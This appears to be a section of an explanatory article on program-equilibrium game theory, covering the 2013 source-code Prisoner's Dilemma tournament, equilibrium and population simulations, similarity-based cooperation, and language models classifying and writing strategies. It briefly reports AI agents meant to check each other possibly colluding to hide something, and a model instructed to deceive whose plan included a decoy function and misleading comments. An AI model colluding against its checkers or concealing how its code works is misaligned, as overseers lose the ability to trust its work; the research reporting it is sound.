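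With three players, even an agreed division may not last. Barasz and colleagues mention three programs that must divide a fixed prize and lose it unless a majority accepts some division. In any division, at least one player gets something, and the other two can do better by voting to split that player's share between themselves.

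## What have tournaments, computations and language models shown?

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong for programs that could read each other's source code. According to his *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), the top three programs all ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. Later work has supported the theory more, though mostly in settings where researchers chose the programs themselves.

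### The 2013 tournament

The tournament had 21 entries, written in the programming language Scheme. Each program played every other program once and did not play a copy of itself. If both programs cooperated, each got 2 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. A program that crashed or took more than ten seconds to answer scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected, so no program could gain by failing to answer.

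A program that reached mutual cooperation in all 20 of its games would have scored 40, just above the winner's 39. Luck mattered a lot with only one game per pair, so a reader reran the whole tournament 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Entry | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
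| **rpglover64** | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| **selbram** | Simulated the opponent and copied it, after an extra test | 34 | 36.2 |
| **Quinn** | Cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise stalled and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| **Three CooperateBots** | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

The two leading programs in the reruns could read their opponents' code, but they hardly ever cooperated. In the original run, selbram's program defected in every game, and Quinn's cooperated only with the three CooperateBots. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and lose the one point it would have earned from mutual defection. The delay did not raise Quinn's own score.

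Several entrants used ideas from the theory. They wrote "MimicBots", which work much like grounded FairBot, five years before Oesterheld published it. But a single simulation doesn't reliably predict what a randomizing program will do, since the program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game.

The entrant nshepperd submitted a simulation-based adaptation of PrudentBot. The first version would have defected against CooperateBot, but nshepperd removed that feature, fearing that other programs would punish it. Three people then entered CooperateBot. One of them had tested the strategies under discussion and found that CooperateBot did fairly well, because many of those strategies checked how an opponent treats CooperateBot. nshepperd's program scored 25, partly because it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran its own simulations. Another entrant noticed that their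 program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but left it unchanged.

The tournament provides little evidence about whether the theory works when people implement it correctly. At least four of the 21 programs were random, many entrants were new to Scheme, and a program that cooperated with its own copy got no credit for it. Mennen was disappointed with the results and didn't want to run another tournament without better rules.

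### Eight programs without bugs or luck

Duclaux and colleagues proved what each program does instead of running it. They chose eight programs, three of them from Mennen's tournament. CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot are familiar by now. The other four simulate their opponents:

- **TitForTatBot** does whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- **DBot** does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
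- **OBot** cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** cooperates with programs that pass two tests. They must defect against DefectBot, and they must cooperate either with CooperateBot or with a program that copies whatever it sees them do in a simulation.

DBot, OBot and EBot are the three programs from 2013. The table gives the row program's payoff against each opponent when the limit on proof length is large enough. A 2 means that both programs cooperate, and a 0 means that both defect. A 3 means that only the row program defects, and a −1 means that only its opponent defects.

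| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
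| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The starred entries rest on an unproved assumption. DBot and EBot cooperate with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. For DupocBot to cooperate in return, it needs a short proof that its own search against DefectBot fails. Whether such a proof exists involves the unsolved problem of short consistency proofs. The table assumes that the proof is too long. If it is short enough, both pairings end in mutual cooperation.

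Duclaux and colleagues then computed every equilibrium in which players choose among these eight programs, possibly at random. With the standard payoffs, the equilibria fall into three groups:

| Group | What each player submits | Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 1 | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third, EBot a sixth | 11/18 | 1.5 |
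| **Full defection** | DefectBot, alone or mixed with up to one third OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. To see why, suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t, and DupocBot otherwise. These three programs all cooperate with each other, so the other player gets a payoff of 2 by submitting any of them.

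1. DefectBot would earn 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, or 3c on average. To keep this from exceeding 2, c can be at most 2/3.
2. OBot would earn 2c + 3t, because it exploits TitForTatBot. This must not exceed 2 either, so t is at most (2 − 2c)/3.
3. That leaves at least (1 − c)/3 for DupocBot, which is smallest when c is 2/3, and then equals 1/9.

The other programs rely on DupocBot for protection. But the 1/9 figure depends on which programs are available. CIMCIC is also unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, so if it is available, two players can both submit it and cooperate without any DupocBots.

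### Which equilibrium would a population reach?

Some readers of Mennen's results had suggested a tournament with several generations, in which successful programs become more common. Duclaux and colleagues simulated something similar. They drew 1,000 random starting populations with different shares of the eight programs, and let a program's share grow whenever that program earned more than average.

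All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived in 955 of them, and DupocBot survived in all 1,000, with a final share between 15% and 100%. Exploiting CooperateBot is an advantage only while there are enough CooperateBots to exploit, whereas DupocBot earns 2 from every cooperative survivor and never loses to a defector. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but no population reached it.

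The result mostly survives changes to the setup:

| Setup | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| **The eight programs** | 100% |
| **Without CupodBot** | 100% |
| **With two "troll" programs added** | 97.5% |
| **With the trolls, CIMCIC and a mirror image of CIMCIC added** | 100% |
| **The eight programs, if the missing proofs are short enough** | 95.9% |

One of the trolls, DupocTrollBot, cooperates even with DefectBot but not with DupocBot, so it helps defectors at DupocBot's expense. In the last row, the remaining 41 populations were still at mutual defection when the simulation ended. DupocBot can invade such a population, but only very slowly.

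I'd put more weight on the mechanism than on the percentages, because the researchers picked the programs and nobody knows how often real programmers would submit each one.

### Knowing only part of the opponent's identity

In the same paper, each program can receive a list of possible opponents, with a probability for each, instead of the real opponent's code. Programs closer to the real opponent get higher probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues measure closeness by counting either the opponents against which two programs make different moves or the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's.

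They measure transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information removes. The measure runs from 0, where the program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces.

Each program also has a level of caution. It works out what it would do against each candidate on the list, and cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. With caution 0.8, that total must be at least 80%. This rule makes DupocBot exploitable, since the real opponent may be one of the remaining candidates.

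Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at these levels of transparency:

| Caution | Transparency needed, closeness by behaviour | Transparency needed, closeness by code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With caution 0.8 and closeness measured by behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they keep cycling and cooperate mutually about a fifth of the time.

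These figures also assume that DupocBot's missing proofs are too long to fit within its search limit. If they do fit, cautious programs can sustain full cooperation at some low levels of transparency, lose it at higher levels, and regain it at even higher ones, so there is no single threshold.

The thresholds also depend on the rule the programs follow. The real opponent always has the highest probability on the list, so a program that acted on its single best guess would be right at any transparency above 0. None of the eight programs does this, and one with a better rule could need much less information than the table suggests.

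Information about an opponent's program doesn't help if each player can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium without random choice then has the same outcome as one in the base game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an opponent's program on a fixed set of programs has this weakness if the tested program can detect that its real opponent isn't in the set.

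Duclaux and colleagues don't think more cooperation is always good. They are interested in AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work, where "cooperating" would mean colluding to hide something, so a designer might want to keep the agents below the threshold.

### Seeing only how alike the players are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues reduce what each player learns about the other to a single number that measures how different their policies are. They imagine that a trusted mediator might supply this number.

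In the main example, each player picks a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than their threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the thresholds are ½ and ¾, the gap is ¼, so the first player cooperates with probability ¼ and the second with probability ½.

If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. To see why this is stable, suppose player 1 lowers their threshold by a small amount x:

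1. The gap is now x, so player 2 sees a difference above 1 with probability x, and cooperates with probability 1 − x.
2. Player 1 sees the same gap and also has a lower threshold, so player 1 cooperates with probability 1 − 2x.
3. With the standard payoffs, player 1 earns 3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x, which is less than 2.

Player 1 can't become more likely to defect without also becoming less like player 2. CliqueBot relies on the same principle, but it defects at the smallest difference, whereas here a small difference makes defection only slightly more likely.

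There are other equilibria. Any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 are stable, so the players could settle on ½ and cooperate only half the time. If both thresholds are 0 or below, the players always defect.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, one number can support every outcome in which each player gets at least their minimax value. This result is limited because the measure can be designed around the intended outcome. It can be 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise, in which case the mediator does CliqueBot's comparison. A second theorem is more informative. If the measure meets some natural conditions, such as never rating another policy as more similar to yours than an exact copy, then the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and gives both players the same payoff. That rules out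 unequal payoffs like 2.5 and 0.5, which ordinary program games allow.

They also trained neural networks to play games of this kind, with each network in turn learning the best reply to the other. Networks that started from random settings generally ended up defecting. Networks that were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and respond selfishly to random policies reached partly cooperative equilibria.

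### Adjusting a program by small steps

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) returns to full access but replaces programs with numbers. Each player chooses a setting from −5 to 5, θ₁ for Player 1 and θ₂ for Player 2. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and Player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player responds to the other's setting, and at γ = 0 neither responds.

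Both players start with settings near 0, where each cooperates about half the time, and repeatedly adjust them in whatever direction raises their own payoff. If player 1 raises θ₁ slightly, player 1's chance of cooperating goes up a little and player 2's goes up by γ times as much. With the standard payoffs, player 1's own cooperation lowers its payoff by one unit and player 2's cooperation raises it by three. Player 1 therefore gains by cooperating more if 3γ is more than 1, or γ is above 1/3.

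Todorov and colleagues derive the general formula and test it on four games with different payoffs. The threshold is 3/7 in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5/7 in a version with a stronger temptation to defect. Simulated learners switched from defecting to cooperating near the predicted thresholds.

Players can learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium. At a coupling of 0.7, which is above 3/7, they drift towards the cooperative extreme, where both settings are 5. Each could then gain about 1 by switching to a very different setting, but players who learn in small steps would never find it. At a coupling of 1.5, the cooperative extreme is an equilibrium.

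The main weakness of the basic model is that players can't choose the coupling. At γ = 1.5, suppose player 2's setting is 5 and player 1 chooses −5, the least cooperative setting. Player 1 still cooperates with probability σ(2.5), about 92%, while player 2 cooperates only 8% of the time. Nobody can submit anything like DefectBot against such an opponent, so the model leaves out unconditional defection, the deviation that makes the Prisoner's Dilemma hard.

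Todorov and colleagues partly address this with a neural version in which the players also learn how strongly to respond to each other. Players that began with a coupling of 1.5 kept cooperating, but those that began with no response to either setting didn't reliably learn to cooperate, much like the randomly initialised networks in the similarity experiments.

### Reading code is not proving what it does

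Language models can read programs that weren't designed for proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The model had to predict from a strategy's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategy to determine the correct answer.

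To check that the models weren't just recognising famous names, they also removed comments and hid the names of strategies, and in the hardest version scrambled every name in the code. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the last three models told to reason step by step:

| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
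| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Scrambling the names lowered the stronger models' scores only slightly, so they must have followed the logic to some extent. Strategies that use random numbers were harder to classify. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

When DupocBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, the opponent does cooperate, whoever wrote it, but a model that labels programs correctly seven times out of eight can be wrong in any particular game. That might be tolerable if the errors were random. A program that mistook DefectBot for a cooperator 12% of the time would lose 0.12 per game on average, about the same as grounded FairBot with e = 0.12. But an opponent's programmer could cause errors deliberately, and the strategies in the library weren't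 written to fool a reader.

The test also measures how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, which may differ from how it treats the program reading it. OBot uses this difference to exploit TitForTatBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with it, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot.

Classification does have one advantage over proof search. DupocBot defects against a cooperative program if the proof that it cooperates is too long, but a language model can still make a reasonable guess.

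### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi-K2, write the programs. Two copies of the model each wrote a Python program, and the programs played a ten-round game with access to each other's current code. Each copy then saw the other's program and wrote a new one. This continued for ten versions, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

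The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers gave the model one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where that helped.

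A second model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. Programs with the cooperative goal mostly defended themselves against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it, but rarely tried to exploit it. Programs with the deceptive goal tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints with any frequency. They took some points from the cooperative programs but did not do much better than their opponents overall. Programs with any of the three goals generally scored highest against cooperative opponents.

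One deceptive program for the Coin Game predicted the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result. It took its prediction rule from the opponent's previous program and never looked at the current one. The model's written plan called for a decoy function and misleading comments to hide how the program worked, but the finished program contained neither.

That program was typical in one respect, since programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. The model still reacted to its opponent, and GPT-4o classified fewer than 10% of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. But the model read the opponent's code between games, when it could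 rewrite its own program. With ten rounds to play, the programs had little need for methods like those of CliqueBot or DupocBot.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate which goals would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximisers took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

A smaller experiment came closer to the theory. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just exact copies. In ten 20-round games between two independently written programs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 cases out of 306. Two independently written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected throughout.

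It's hard to say how much of this came from recognising similar code, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on Tit for Tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did only that would cooperate in every round without reading each other's code. Pairing each program with a cooperator whose code looks nothing like its own would help to separate the two explanations, since Tit for Tat would still cooperate but a program that relied on similarity should defect.
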